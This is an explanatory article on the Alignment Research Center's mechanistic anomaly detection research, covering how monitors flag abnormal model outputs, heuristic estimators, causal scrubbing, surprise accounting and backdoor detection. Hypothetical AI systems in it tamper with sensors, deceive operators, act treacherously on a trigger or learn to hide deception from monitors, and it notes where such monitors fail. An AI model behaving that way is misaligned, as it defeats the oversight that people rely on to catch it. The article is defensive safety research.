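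The set also needs updating. If an owner with five cameras installs a sixth, Xu expects the system to ignore the new camera when choosing actions, because the overseer has defined a safe diamond in terms of the first five. The owner would have to collect new trusted cases in which all six cameras are correct, perhaps using the old cameras to check the new one. Xu thinks this should work if changes are gradual. Replacing every camera at once could leave the owner with no reliable way to certify the new set.

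### Acting on a flag

Xu called what happens after a flag "a bit confusing", and developers' options depend on how early the flag arrives. A flag is least disruptive to act on during training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a study of detectors that use a model's internal features, proposes identifying anomalous training signals so that developers can investigate or discard them. Mistakenly discarding a harmless example wastes a little data, so developers can tolerate many false alarms.

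The detector can also flag a plan before the system acts on it. Christiano proposes that the vault's owner accept a plan only if the diamond appears safe and it isn't plausible that it appears safe for an abnormal reason. The owner can reject a flagged plan and try another without shutting anything down, if the search can find an acceptable plan that the detector doesn't flag.

Once a system is in use, how operators can handle a flagged output depends on how much harm a single output can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where the worst case matters. Operators in a low-stakes setting can let a flagged output through, review it later and retrain the model if necessary, but in a high-stakes setting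 they have to withhold the output until they have judged it.

Xu suggests that, if there is time for review, the monitor could initially flag every mechanism that didn't occur in training. People would inspect each flagged case and add the harmless mechanisms to an approved list. Alarms should become rarer as the list grows, at least while conditions stay much the same. But if reviewers mistake tampering for something harmless and approve it, the monitor will let the same kind of tampering through next time.

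If the reviewers find real misbehaviour, the developers can shut the model down and retrain it. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger describes a way to choose where to restart. Developers would save versions of the model during training, use binary search to find where the unacceptable behaviour appeared, and resume training from just before that point. With a thousand saved versions, this takes about ten tests if the behaviour persisted once it appeared. A flag could make those tests much easier by supplying an input that nobody could have constructed beforehand, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048, which the developers could run through each version they test.

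Retraining may also weaken the monitor. Penalising detected deception can teach a model to hide it, and repeatedly training against anomaly flags could favour harmful mechanisms that the detector fails to distinguish from the usual one. In its overview, ARC nevertheless plans to train against flags for deceptive alignment and reward hacking, and therefore calls for estimates of a model's behaviour that hold up against an adversary.

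Christiano accepted that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, and the research notes *MAD Agenda* explain that people may be relying on the AI for something important. Suppose an AI runs a national power grid and the monitor flags its response to a spreading fault. Stopping the AI could cause the blackout that the response was meant to prevent, but letting it continue could allow an attack on the grid. An older controller that could take over at once would give the operators a third option, but they would have to build it and have it ready before any alarm.

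More time doesn't help when nobody can adequately review the flagged case. If a plan would fool every instrument and expert, reviewers learn from the flag that something unusual is happening, but they can't provide a good or bad label to use in retraining. They can refuse all such plans, including any good ones. This policy is workable for a vault, whose owner can usually wait for another plan, but not in an emergency where every available plan is unusual and refusing them all is also dangerous.

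## What counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour

A monitor that checks whether a new output has its usual cause needs an explanation of that cause in a form a program can use. For the vault, the explanation has to cover why the millions of pixels in the predicted footage consistently show what looks like the same diamond from every camera angle. The Alignment Research Center wants an account of how the network's weights produce this pattern on the trusted inputs, and a way to check whether the account still applies to a single new input. Statistics alone can't provide that check. If the diamond is safe in 99 per cent of the cases where it appears on camera, an overseer still can't tell whether a particular case belongs to the other 1 per cent.

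### Why proofs and readable accounts fall short

Jacob Hilton considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks, although proofs seem like good candidates for explanations because a computer can check them without understanding them. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), he draws this conclusion from work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network trained on a simple algorithmic task. Their longest proof checks every input and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Proofs between these extremes use the network's structure, but the shorter ones give weaker guarantees. This is because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of any interaction between parts of the network, even if the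 interaction has nothing to do with the behaviour, and these allowances add up.

A pattern is also hard to prove when it arises because nothing special is going on. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of fifteen billiard balls that start in the left half of a frictionless table and move in random directions. If we treat the balls' movements as unrelated, we can calculate that the probability of each ball being on the left after twenty seconds is almost exactly one half. A proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern in the collisions that could make this estimate wrong. For a large physical system, it would also have to show that life rarely evolves there.

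Interpretability researchers aim for what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call faithful simplifications of a network. These may be all that a human reader needs, but a plain-language explanation such as "the network keeps track of the diamond" gives a program nothing to check on a new input, and the details it omits may be the ones that change during tampering. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC expects the structure of networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. Under ARC's plan, an explanation is a text in a formal language that an algorithm takes as input. It may be as large as the network and just as unreadable.

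### Treating things as unrelated until someone finds a connection

Interpretability researchers already make estimates without proving them. If strong weights connect a curve-detecting neuron to another curve detector in a later layer, they conclude that the earlier neuron drives the later one, without first proving that no other neuron cancels the signal.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the underlying rule the presumption of independence. Under this rule, someone who knows of no connection between two events estimates the probability of both by multiplying their separate probabilities, and revises the estimate if a connection turns up. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) names a 2012 essay by the mathematician Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier attempt to formalise such reasoning.

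Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are a standard example. A random number below *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*. Treating "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent gives about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs below *N*, which grows without limit. The same calculation predicts just as many pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 1, but that estimate must be revised because one of the two numbers is always even. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

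Corrections can also be drastic. The presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but the equation has none. The calculation treats each value of *a* as an independent chance of finding a solution, but every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

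To make this kind of reasoning exact, Christiano and colleagues look for a program they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity *X* and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(*X*, π₁, …, πₙ). A proof checker, by contrast, reaches no verdict on a statement if the purported proof is invalid. In an example from ARC, *X* is the sum of twenty digits that are hard to compute. With no arguments, the guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that works out one digit as 5 changes only the guess for that digit, so the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.

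Christiano and colleagues want such an estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that Ẽ(*aX* + *bY*) = *a*Ẽ(*X*) + *b*Ẽ(*Y*) when the arguments are the same.
- For any proof that *X* ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments anyone adds (respect for proofs).
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
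- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to connect *X* and *Y*, then Ẽ(*XY*) = Ẽ(*X*)Ẽ(*Y*).

They knew of no estimator that has all six. They could state the rules about irrelevant arguments and unconnected quantities only informally, because it isn't clear what makes an argument irrelevant or what counts as a reason to connect two quantities.

By design, a new argument need not improve the estimate. Suppose three hidden numbers are each +1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who selects arguments to mislead the estimator can usually succeed.

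### Following averages through a layer

The most developed method in the 2022 paper follows averages through a calculation one step at a time. Each layer of a neural network forms weighted sums of earlier values and then applies a nonlinear operation. A small calculation with the same two stages is enough to show the method. Take two independent inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Add first, then multiply:

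*u* = *z*₁ + *z*₂

*v* = 1 + *z*₂

*w* = *uv*.

Mean propagation tracks only the average of each value. It gives averages of 0 for *u* and 1 for *v*, which are exact because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For the product *w*, it multiplies these averages as if *u* and *v* were independent, which gives 0 × 1 = 0. The true average is 1. The estimate is wrong because *u* and *v* both contain *z*₂ and so tend to rise and fall together.

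Covariance propagation also tracks how much each pair of values varies together. The covariance of *u* and *v* is 1, all of it due to the shared *z*₂. The rule for the average of a product becomes

E[*uv*] = E[*u*]E[*v*] + Cov(*u*, *v*) = 0 + 1 = 1,

which is correct.

Before going on to the next layer, the method needs the variance of *w* and its covariance with the other values in use. These depend on how three or four values vary together, which the method hasn't tracked. It fills the gap by treating the values as jointly Gaussian, so that their means and covariances determine everything else. The variance of *w* is then

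Cov(*u*, *v*)² + 2Cov(*u*, *v*)E[*u*]E[*v*] + Var(*u*)Var(*v*) + Var(*u*)E[*v*]² + Var(*v*)E[*u*]²

= 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5.

The method repeats these steps with *w* as one of the inputs to the next layer.

Everything so far is exact because *u* and *v* are Gaussian. Their product isn't Gaussian, so later layers can introduce errors. A simple case is the average of *z*⁶, calculated as *z*² × *z*² × *z*² for a single standard normal input *z*. Covariance propagation correctly gives *z*² a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, but it estimates the average of *z*⁶ as 7 when the true value is 15.

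Cumulant propagation can supply the missing 8. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution, starting with the mean and the variance. The third cumulant of a single value reflects how lopsided its distribution is. For three values, the joint third cumulant κ is the part of their shared variation that no pair accounts for:

E[*XYZ*] = E[*X*]E[*Y*]E[*Z*] + E[*X*]Cov(*Y*, *Z*) + E[*Y*]Cov(*X*, *Z*) + E[*Z*]Cov(*X*, *Y*) + κ(*X*, *Y*, *Z*).

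When all three values are *z*², this is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 15. Covariance propagation left out the 8 because a Gaussian distribution has no cumulants beyond the second. Cumulant propagation tracks some of the higher cumulants and sets the rest to zero. This extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups. ARC now applies it to whole networks, computing each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

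Tracking every pair among *n* values takes about *n*² steps, and larger groups take more. Including only the few combinations that matter in an argument saves work, and the estimator then treats everything else as unrelated. But when Christiano and colleagues tracked cumulants selectively like this, the method sometimes gave a negative estimate for the average of a square. That conflicts with respect for proofs, since the square of a real number can't be negative. They believed a corrected algorithm probably exists and made finding it their priority for this part of the research.

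### Two bits with a shared source

A smaller example shows how an estimate of this kind can serve as an explanation. Suppose a network computes two bits, *A* and *B*, each of which is on in half of the trusted cases. If they were unrelated, both would be on in a quarter of the cases, but in fact both are on in half. The weights reveal that *A* and *B* each copy another bit, *S*, which is on half the time. The variance of *S* is 1/4, so the covariance of its two copies is also 1/4, and

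E[*AB*] = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/2.

The argument that *A* and *B* both copy *S* raises the estimate from 1/4 to the observed 1/2, so nothing on the trusted set is left unexplained.

Suppose a rare override, *T*, can also switch on both *A* and *B* but was off in every trusted case. On a new input, *S* is off and *T* is on, and *A* and *B* come on together, as they often have before. If *A* and *B* were copying *S*, both would be off and *AB* would be 0, but the network gives 1. The explanation therefore doesn't cover this output, and a monitor could use the mismatch to raise an alarm. If *S* and *T* are both on, copying *S* gives the right answer, so the explanation does cover the output.

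A description of the pattern alone would miss the override, because "*A* and *B* always agree" is true of every trusted case and remains true when *T* switches both of them on. The explanation fails on the new input because it specifies how the two bits come to agree and leaves out *T*. A longer explanation that listed *T* as another source would have covered the new case too.

### Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

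*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, offers a different notion of explanation. The Alignment Research Center thought this notion might serve the same purpose but expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties.

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's actual computation, a simpler diagram of the computation it is hypothesised to perform, and a map that matches each node of the simpler diagram to a node of the network. Under the hypothesis, unmatched parts of the network are irrelevant to the behaviour.

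To test the hypothesis, researchers swap activations between inputs. If two inputs give the same value at a node of the simpler diagram, swapping the matching activations shouldn't affect the network's performance. Irrelevant parts can take their activations from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing replacements at random and making them throughout the network. The researchers then measure how well the altered network performs.

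For the two bits, a tester picks a case with *S* on, then replaces its *A* with the *A* from another such case and its *B* with the *B* from a third. Both bits are still on. The tester does the same for cases with *S* off, and *AB* averages 1/2 as before. If a hypothesis treated *B* as irrelevant, the tester would take *B* from a random case. The average would then fall to 1/4, and the hypothesis would fail.

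A more common test sets an activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that this can put the network into states it never normally enters. An activation taken from another input stays within the usual range but carries no information about the current input.

The team tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. The team's hypotheses preserved between 72 and 88 per cent of the network's performance, and the most detailed one scored lowest. It also studied how a two-layer language model repeats sequences. For example, if a surname followed a first name earlier in a text, the model may predict the same surname when the first name appears again. A simple account of this behaviour preserved 35 per cent of performance, and a revised one that let information flow along more routes preserved 86 per cent.

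The override shows one of the method's weaknesses. Because *T* is off throughout the trusted set, "copies *S*" and "copies *S* or *T*" permit exactly the same swaps, so the test can't distinguish them. Redwood Research acknowledges that this problem arises for any two features that coincide on the data. Some hypotheses are also hard to test because too few inputs match. The method requires inputs to match exactly, which rules out most swaps for a feature that varies continuously. In the worst case, computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

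An incomplete hypothesis can also pass. A network may use a rule of thumb together with a circuit that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, suppression only hurts performance. A hypothesis that ignores the suppressing circuit then overstates what the rule contributes, which can hide the hypothesis's other omissions. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever the added detail changes the result most.

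It is also unclear how high an explanation's score has to be. A few months after publication, a member of the team said they were "pretty confused" about what the percentages mean, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as telling two mechanisms apart. In a later review of the work, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that the disappointing scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. A commenter took him to mean explanations that people can fully understand, which mechanistic anomaly detection does not need. Not needing them may not help much, because ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* tentatively expects the obstacles to ARC's plans to have counterparts in mechanistic interpretability.

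### Measuring how much surprise remains

A score for preserved performance also doesn't account for how complicated a hypothesis is. Under the hypothesis that every detail of the network matters, no informative swap is possible, so the score is perfect. Christiano and colleagues noticed a similar problem with proofs. Someone can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by checking every input, but this doesn't explain why every check succeeds.

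Hilton's remedy, surprise accounting, charges an explanation for its own complexity as well as for what it fails to explain:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight yes-or-no inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If each output were a coin toss, that would be 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This fact takes one bit to specify, because the gate could have been an AND. The NOT gates in the bottom half of the circuit also follow a regular pattern relative to those in the top half, and wherever the top half has an AND the bottom half has an OR, and vice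 versa. Together these patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, so one half is always TRUE and the final OR always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

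To judge whether an explanation is complete, Hilton compares its total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, because a low total isn't enough to show completeness. He had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, then copying and negating it, so he knew there was almost certainly no further structure to find. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

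The same accounting applies to *A* and *B*. Two unrelated fair bits agree half the time, so 100 trusted cases of agreement contain 100 bits of surprise. If *A* and *B* might each be copying any of sixteen bits, specifying *S* takes four bits for each, or eight in total, and leaves no surprise. Adding *T* would make the explanation longer without explaining anything more, so the explanation that leaves out the override scores better. If *T* had been on in enough of the trusted cases, including it would have removed more bits of surprise than it added to the explanation.

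These totals depend on which alternatives we consider. The one bit for the OR gate assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate. Picking out OR from all sixteen possible two-input gates would take four bits. For a trained network, it is much less obvious which alternatives to consider.

### What "mechanistic" means

The simplest way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand of them, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument could provide. But the results would be the same if the circuit were rewritten to compute the same function in a way nobody could follow. The samples therefore indicate that there is some reason for the behaviour, but not what that reason is.

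ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it comes from the reason for the network's behaviour. In 2025 ARC loosely described this as deducing a network's average output from its structure. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network with *n*-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. An estimate based on sampling would be 1. The mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred known outputs are 1 and the estimated average for the rest is still 0. It could rise to 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

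ARC suggested as a rule of thumb that mechanistic methods avoid random sampling, but conceded that this wasn't entirely correct. Christiano and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that a fixed, random-looking list of inputs involves no chance, yet reveals no more about why a behaviour occurs than a random sample does. ARC's 2026 overview adds that a mechanistic method may use randomness to decide what to examine. Its example is estimating whether numbers up to 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. If each even case counts as +1 and each odd one as −1, a million randomly chosen numbers might add up to 20,000. Sampling would estimate the average as 20,000 divided by a million, or 0.02. If the unexamined numbers are instead presumed to balance out, the mechanistic estimate is 20,000 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00002.

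The overview usually defines a mechanistic method as one that never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as to its outputs. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred samples, a mechanistic method can't assume that they do so in general, and has to derive the connection from the weights. Examining neurons one by one isn't enough either, because deception could arise from interactions among many neurons even though no single neuron can be deceptive. ARC therefore tries to break a network's behaviour into simple pieces that have no evident way of working together.

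ARC admits that none of this formally defines "mechanistic". In 2025 its opinions about which methods are mechanistic were strong enough to guide its research, but the principle it was pursuing was not fully formal because it contained the word "mechanistic". The 2026 overview still offers no clear definition, so deciding whether an estimate is mechanistic requires judgement that nobody can yet automate.

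## Turning an explanation into an alarm

Suppose an overseer has an explanation of why the diamond looks safe on the trusted set. The simplest way to turn it into an alarm is to use it to make predictions. In the version that *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) describes, the explanation identifies features of the model's activations, such as the product of three activations, that cause the model to earn high reward on trusted inputs. When the model earns high reward on a new input, the detector tries to predict that reward from the same features alone, and flags the input if the prediction falls short. Running the model would give the reward directly, but would not show whether those features caused it.

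This test can miss sensor tampering if the explanation itself includes tampering, as Christiano expects it to when tampering could have occurred in the trusted cases. The explanation would then correctly predict a reassuring picture when somebody tampers with the cameras, so the detector would raise no alarm. The appendix to Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center addresses this by testing parts of the explanation as well as the whole.

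### The rule for separate reasons

Christiano starts with a simplified setting in which a behaviour can occur for *N* separate reasons, with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. The overseer doesn't know which reasons are bad, only that together they account for at most the tolerated share ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. Any set of reasons that covers the rest could therefore be the complete set of good ones, and Christiano calls such a set plausibly good. A set *S* qualifies if

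(sum of the probabilities in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

For a new case, the detector calculates how much of the behaviour each plausibly good set explains and takes the lowest figure as the score. A score near 1 means that the usual reasons explain the behaviour, whichever set turns out to be good. A score near 0 means that at least one plausibly good set explains almost none of the behaviour, so the detector treats the case as abnormal.

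Taking the lowest figure makes the rule cautious. If the overseer is right about ε, the true set of good reasons is among the plausibly good sets, so the score cannot exceed the share that good reasons actually explain. A case due entirely to tampering therefore scores 0, even though the detector does not identify which reason is the tampering.

A hypothetical vault predictor shows a safe diamond in every trusted case. In 60 per cent of them it does so because it predicts that nobody will approach the vault, in 30 per cent because it predicts that the lock will stop a thief, and in 9.99 per cent because it predicts that a guard will. In the remaining 0.01 per cent, it predicts that a thief will take the diamond and loop the camera footage. The table gives the score of a new case with just one of these causes.

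| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Score if ε = 0.001 | Score if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approaches | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| The lock stops a thief | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.0999 | 1 | 0 |
| A thief loops the footage | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

With ε = 0.001, the detector can leave out reasons that together account for at most 0.1 per cent of the behaviour. Only the looped footage is that rare, so the detector flags only the cases with looped footage. With ε = 0.1, it can also leave out the guard. It then flags a tenth of ordinary cases, and only one in a thousand of its alarms involves tampering.

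Making ε too small is worse, because at 0.00005 the detector would have to include the looped footage and let it pass. Any ε from 0.0001 to just under 0.0999 works perfectly here. In general, an ε can cover all the bad reasons without causing false alarms only if every honest reason is more common than all the bad ones combined.

### Terms of a sum

The rule works only if leaving out a reason makes the explanation worse. To leave a quiet night unexplained, the detector would have to drop the reason that covers 60 per cent of trusted cases, and the remaining explanation would no longer be plausibly good.

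If any classifier could serve as a sub-explanation, the detector could use one that accepts every trusted case and rejects only the new one. This classifier covers the whole trusted set, so it is plausibly good however small ε is, but it explains none of the new case. Every new input, even an ordinary one, would therefore score 0.

Christiano wants the detector to pick terms out of a sum, which prevents this. If *f*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*x*) + *g*₃(*x*), the detector can keep *g*₃ or drop it, but it can't keep *g*₃ on the trusted inputs and drop it on the new one. If it drops a term, the explanation no longer covers any trusted case that depends on that term.

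In the comments on his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano proposes checking every subset of a single explanation π that still accounts for the behaviour in training. If any such subset fails to cover a new input, that raises an alarm, even if other subsets cover it. He would also consider checking entirely different explanations, if that didn't introduce false alarms. But he lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the problems that may have no solution.

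Selection can also distort the search for π, because a searcher can mislead an estimator by reporting only the facts that push its estimate one way. Xu explained on AXRP that he prefers to fix this by giving the estimator everything the searcher looked at. That fix doesn't seem to work for choosing a sub-explanation, where the detector deliberately ignores mechanisms it already knows about, so the two stages would need different rules about what the detector may ignore.

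### False alarms on ordinary cases

The false-alarm rate can be much higher than ε. If each case has a single reason, the detector flags every reason whose share of ordinary cases is at most ε, and there may be many such reasons. With *N* reasons, the detector can flag a share of ordinary cases as large as *N* × ε.

Xu states essentially the same test with a threshold of 99.9 per cent, which corresponds to ε = 0.001. The detector looks for an argument that explains 99.9 per cent of the variance in the model's behaviour during training but doesn't explain the new output. Such an argument omits something that accounted for at most 0.1 per cent of the variance in training but has a large effect on the new output.

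He expects few false alarms from his simpler alternative, the approved list of mechanisms that occurred in training. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, he puts the false-alarm rate at around one in a million, because anything much more common would already have turned up. But the approved list protects less well against contamination than the ε rule does. In 10,000 trusted cases from the vault example above, there is a 63 per cent chance that the looped footage occurs at least once. It would then be on the list and raise no alarm, while the ε rule with ε = 0.001 would still flag it.

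Xu's estimate is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can account for a large share of ordinary cases. In Christiano's extreme example, there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence. A million trusted cases could include at most a million of these kinds, or 0.1 per cent, so an approved list would flag at least 99.9 per cent of new cases.

The ε rule does no better if ε is one in a billion, because *N* × ε is then 1 and every ordinary case sets off the alarm.

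Christiano's first remedy is a smaller ε, which makes the trusted set harder to verify. If ε is half a billionth, the detector can't leave out even one kind of ordinary case, so every ordinary case scores 1. But the overseer has to be sure that tampering accounts for no more than one in two billion cases in the trusted set.

His second remedy is to keep ε unchanged and ask the AI for a distribution of plans with roughly the usual mixture of reasons. Leaving out any one kind of reason then removes only about a billionth of the behaviour across all the plans, so the distribution scores almost 1. A distribution in which every plan relied on tampering would still score 0.

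A high score doesn't show that every plan is free of tampering. If one plan in a thousand used tampering and the rest were normal, the score would be about 0.999. An owner who picked a plan at random would face a one-in-a-thousand risk, which may be tolerable. The risk could be much higher if the owner picked the plan with the best-looking footage, because that footage might come from tampering.

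### When reasons interact

Christiano acknowledges that real explanations won't separate into independent reasons like this. ARC hopes to extend the rule by dividing an effect into parts and measuring how well a subset of the parts explains a particular instance. A single multiplication shows how this could work and where it becomes unclear.

Suppose a network's output is the product of two internal quantities, *y* and *z*. On the trusted set they vary independently, each with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If *a* and *b* are their distances from the average, then

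*yz* = (3 + *a*)(3 + *b*) = 9 + 3*a* + 3*b* + *ab*.

The average output is 9. The other three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance, 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The interaction term *ab* contributes 1/19 of this, or about 5 per cent. With ε = 0.1, the detector may leave out *ab* but neither of the other two.

If *y* and *z* are both 9 on a new input, the output is 81, which is 72 above average. The two terms the detector has to keep explain 18 each, and the interaction explains the other 36. The score is therefore one half, and someone has to decide whether that is low enough to trigger an alarm.

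If *y* and *z* are both −3, the output is 9, exactly the average. Without the interaction, the estimate would be 9 − 18 − 18 = −27, so the interaction adds 36. A detector that compares predicted outputs with actual ones, as in Neyman's version, would detect that discrepancy. But a detector that calculates what share of the deviation from the average the usual terms explain would give no result, because the deviation is zero.

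Christiano wrote in the comments that cumulant propagation and Wick products had given him a clearer sense of how to attribute an effect to part of an explanation. Wick products split products of random quantities into parts that are uncorrelated when the quantities are Gaussian. The product *ab* is one of the simplest examples.

Leaving out *ab* also makes the estimate contradict itself, because it takes *y* and *z* to be −3 each and their product to be −27. Xu told Filan that some uses of heuristic arguments in anomaly detection require contradictions of this sort. An estimator may have to treat *A* and *B* as each on but "*A* and *B*" as off. No probability distribution over the network's possible states allows this, and that was one of Xu's reasons for rejecting maximum-entropy methods, which choose the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts.

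Algebra gives the list of terms for a single multiplication, but a deep network is harder to separate into parts because the result of one step feeds into many later steps. In the vault example, the predictor might use the same internal representation of a thief's route to predict whether the lock or the guard will stop him. Removing that representation would leave 39.99 per cent of the trusted cases unexplained, which is too many even with ε = 0.1. Cutting only its connection to the guard would leave 9.99 per cent unexplained, which is allowed. Whether the detector flags guards therefore depends on whether the explanation treats that connection as a separate part, and ARC has no general rule for deciding this.

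### The backdoor case that ARC tried first

ARC began with a setting where the parts are easier to list. Christiano reported in November 2022 that about a third of ARC's research concerned how to use explanations for anomaly detection once it had them. The team was focusing on backdoor detection in the special case where covariance propagation, which tracks how pairs of quantities vary together, accurately predicts the variance of a model's output on the training set.

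In this case, the calculated covariances already provide an explanation, so the detector doesn't have to search for one. The backdoor should account for little of the variance, since it barely affects clean inputs. The hope is that a detector could drop the backdoor's terms and still explain nearly all the variance on clean inputs. The remaining terms would then fail to explain the large output on an input that contains the trigger.

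The detector still has to turn an explanation of many cases into a verdict on one input. Covariance is a property of a set of cases, and Xu told Filan that it doesn't make much sense to ask whether two things are correlated on a single data point. Expanding *yz* into terms solves this for one multiplication, but a network applies many such operations in a row, and covariance propagation becomes approximate after the first few.

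Christiano described the special case as work in progress, and ARC doesn't appear to have announced a solution since. When Filan asked about progress in 2023, Xu mentioned a formal statement of what makes a good estimator for circuits whose gates all square their inputs. He also mentioned reductant propagation, a modified form of cumulant propagation that was more accurate on most of the circuits the team had tried. He reported a clearer sense of what anomaly detection requires and which mechanisms will be hard to distinguish. According to ARC's 2026 overview, anomaly detection is now "mostly on the back burner" while researchers try to understand why models achieve a low loss.

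## New mechanisms that are harmless

A monitor that flags every new mechanism will also flag harmless ones. To catch the model that turns murderous on day 50, Xu would be suspicious whenever something that stayed constant in training takes a new value. He told Filan that this rule would also raise an alarm about the year if a model that had only seen dates before 2023 were used in 2024.

Such alarms may be acceptable if new cases keep coming from the same distribution as the trusted ones, because people can review whatever is new and approve it. Xu treats unfamiliar situations as a separate and harder problem. If a meteor were heading for Earth, a useful AI system would have to do something new to deflect it, while a treacherous one might use the distraction to start a rebellion. Both responses would be new, so novelty alone can't distinguish them. In the comments on the Alignment Research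 Center post, Vaniver argued that important cases will typically be like this, because people will want AI to solve problems that nobody has solved before.

### A clever defence

The appendix to Christiano's Alignment Research Center post works through a small example with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both can give reassuring readings in three ways:

- Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
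- Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
- Somebody takes the diamond and tampers with the sensors to hide the theft.

Suppose nobody attempted a theft in any of the trusted cases. "Nobody tries" then explains all of them, and the detector can leave the other two routes out of its explanation. If a new case involves tampering, the explanation doesn't cover it and the detector raises an alarm, as it should. But the explanation doesn't cover a clever defence either, so the detector raises a false alarm for that too. Lowering the tolerated share ε doesn't help, because the defence accounts for none of the trusted cases and the detector can always leave it out.

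The owner could stage some robberies and add the successful defences to the trusted set. This would help with defences that people can think of and check, but the owner wanted an AI system for the others.

Monitoring less of the system doesn't remove the problem. Filan imagined that the devil appears and demands a game of chess, which the AI must win to keep the diamond safe. A monitor that covers only the predictor and treats the plan as an input won't flag the AI's new plan to play chess. But the predictor still has to infer that winning the game will keep the diamond in place, whereas until now walls have kept it there. Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism.

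### Christiano's three replies

Christiano's least important reply is that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be more capable than people. In many cases it could use solutions that no human would understand, provided the diamond still appears on camera by the usual mechanism. Which solutions count as familiar depends on how the AI organises its thinking. A lock of incomprehensible design could pass as normal if a predictor represents every lock simply as something that stops thieves, but it could look like a new mechanism if the predictor works out the physics of each lock from scratch.

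He also replies that flagging unfamiliar cases for human review may be enough to guard against deceptive alignment. The monitor has to catch the model when it turns on its operators, but if reviewers can tell a harmless case from a betrayal, extra alarms only take up their time. In eliciting latent knowledge, however, reviewers can't judge the hard cases, so the method itself has to generalise to them.

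Xu similarly distinguished between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If researchers could handle only familiar conditions, he expected them to solve deceptive alignment, or perhaps just part of it, and to get a version of eliciting latent knowledge that was "not that useful". He thought the research would most likely produce nothing, but guessed that if it did work, it would probably work in unfamiliar conditions too.

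The reply Christiano considers most important is that a better detector might be able to tell the clever defence from tampering. He had a strategy for this, but told Vaniver he was less confident in it than in the general direction of the research. He also doubted that anyone could say much about unfamiliar cases before solving the simpler problem.

### Finding where the sensors' histories meet

Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, so the last part of the causal chain, from the diamond to the sensors, has to be normal. The diamond itself can be there for any reason, just as the patient can be cured by a new drug.

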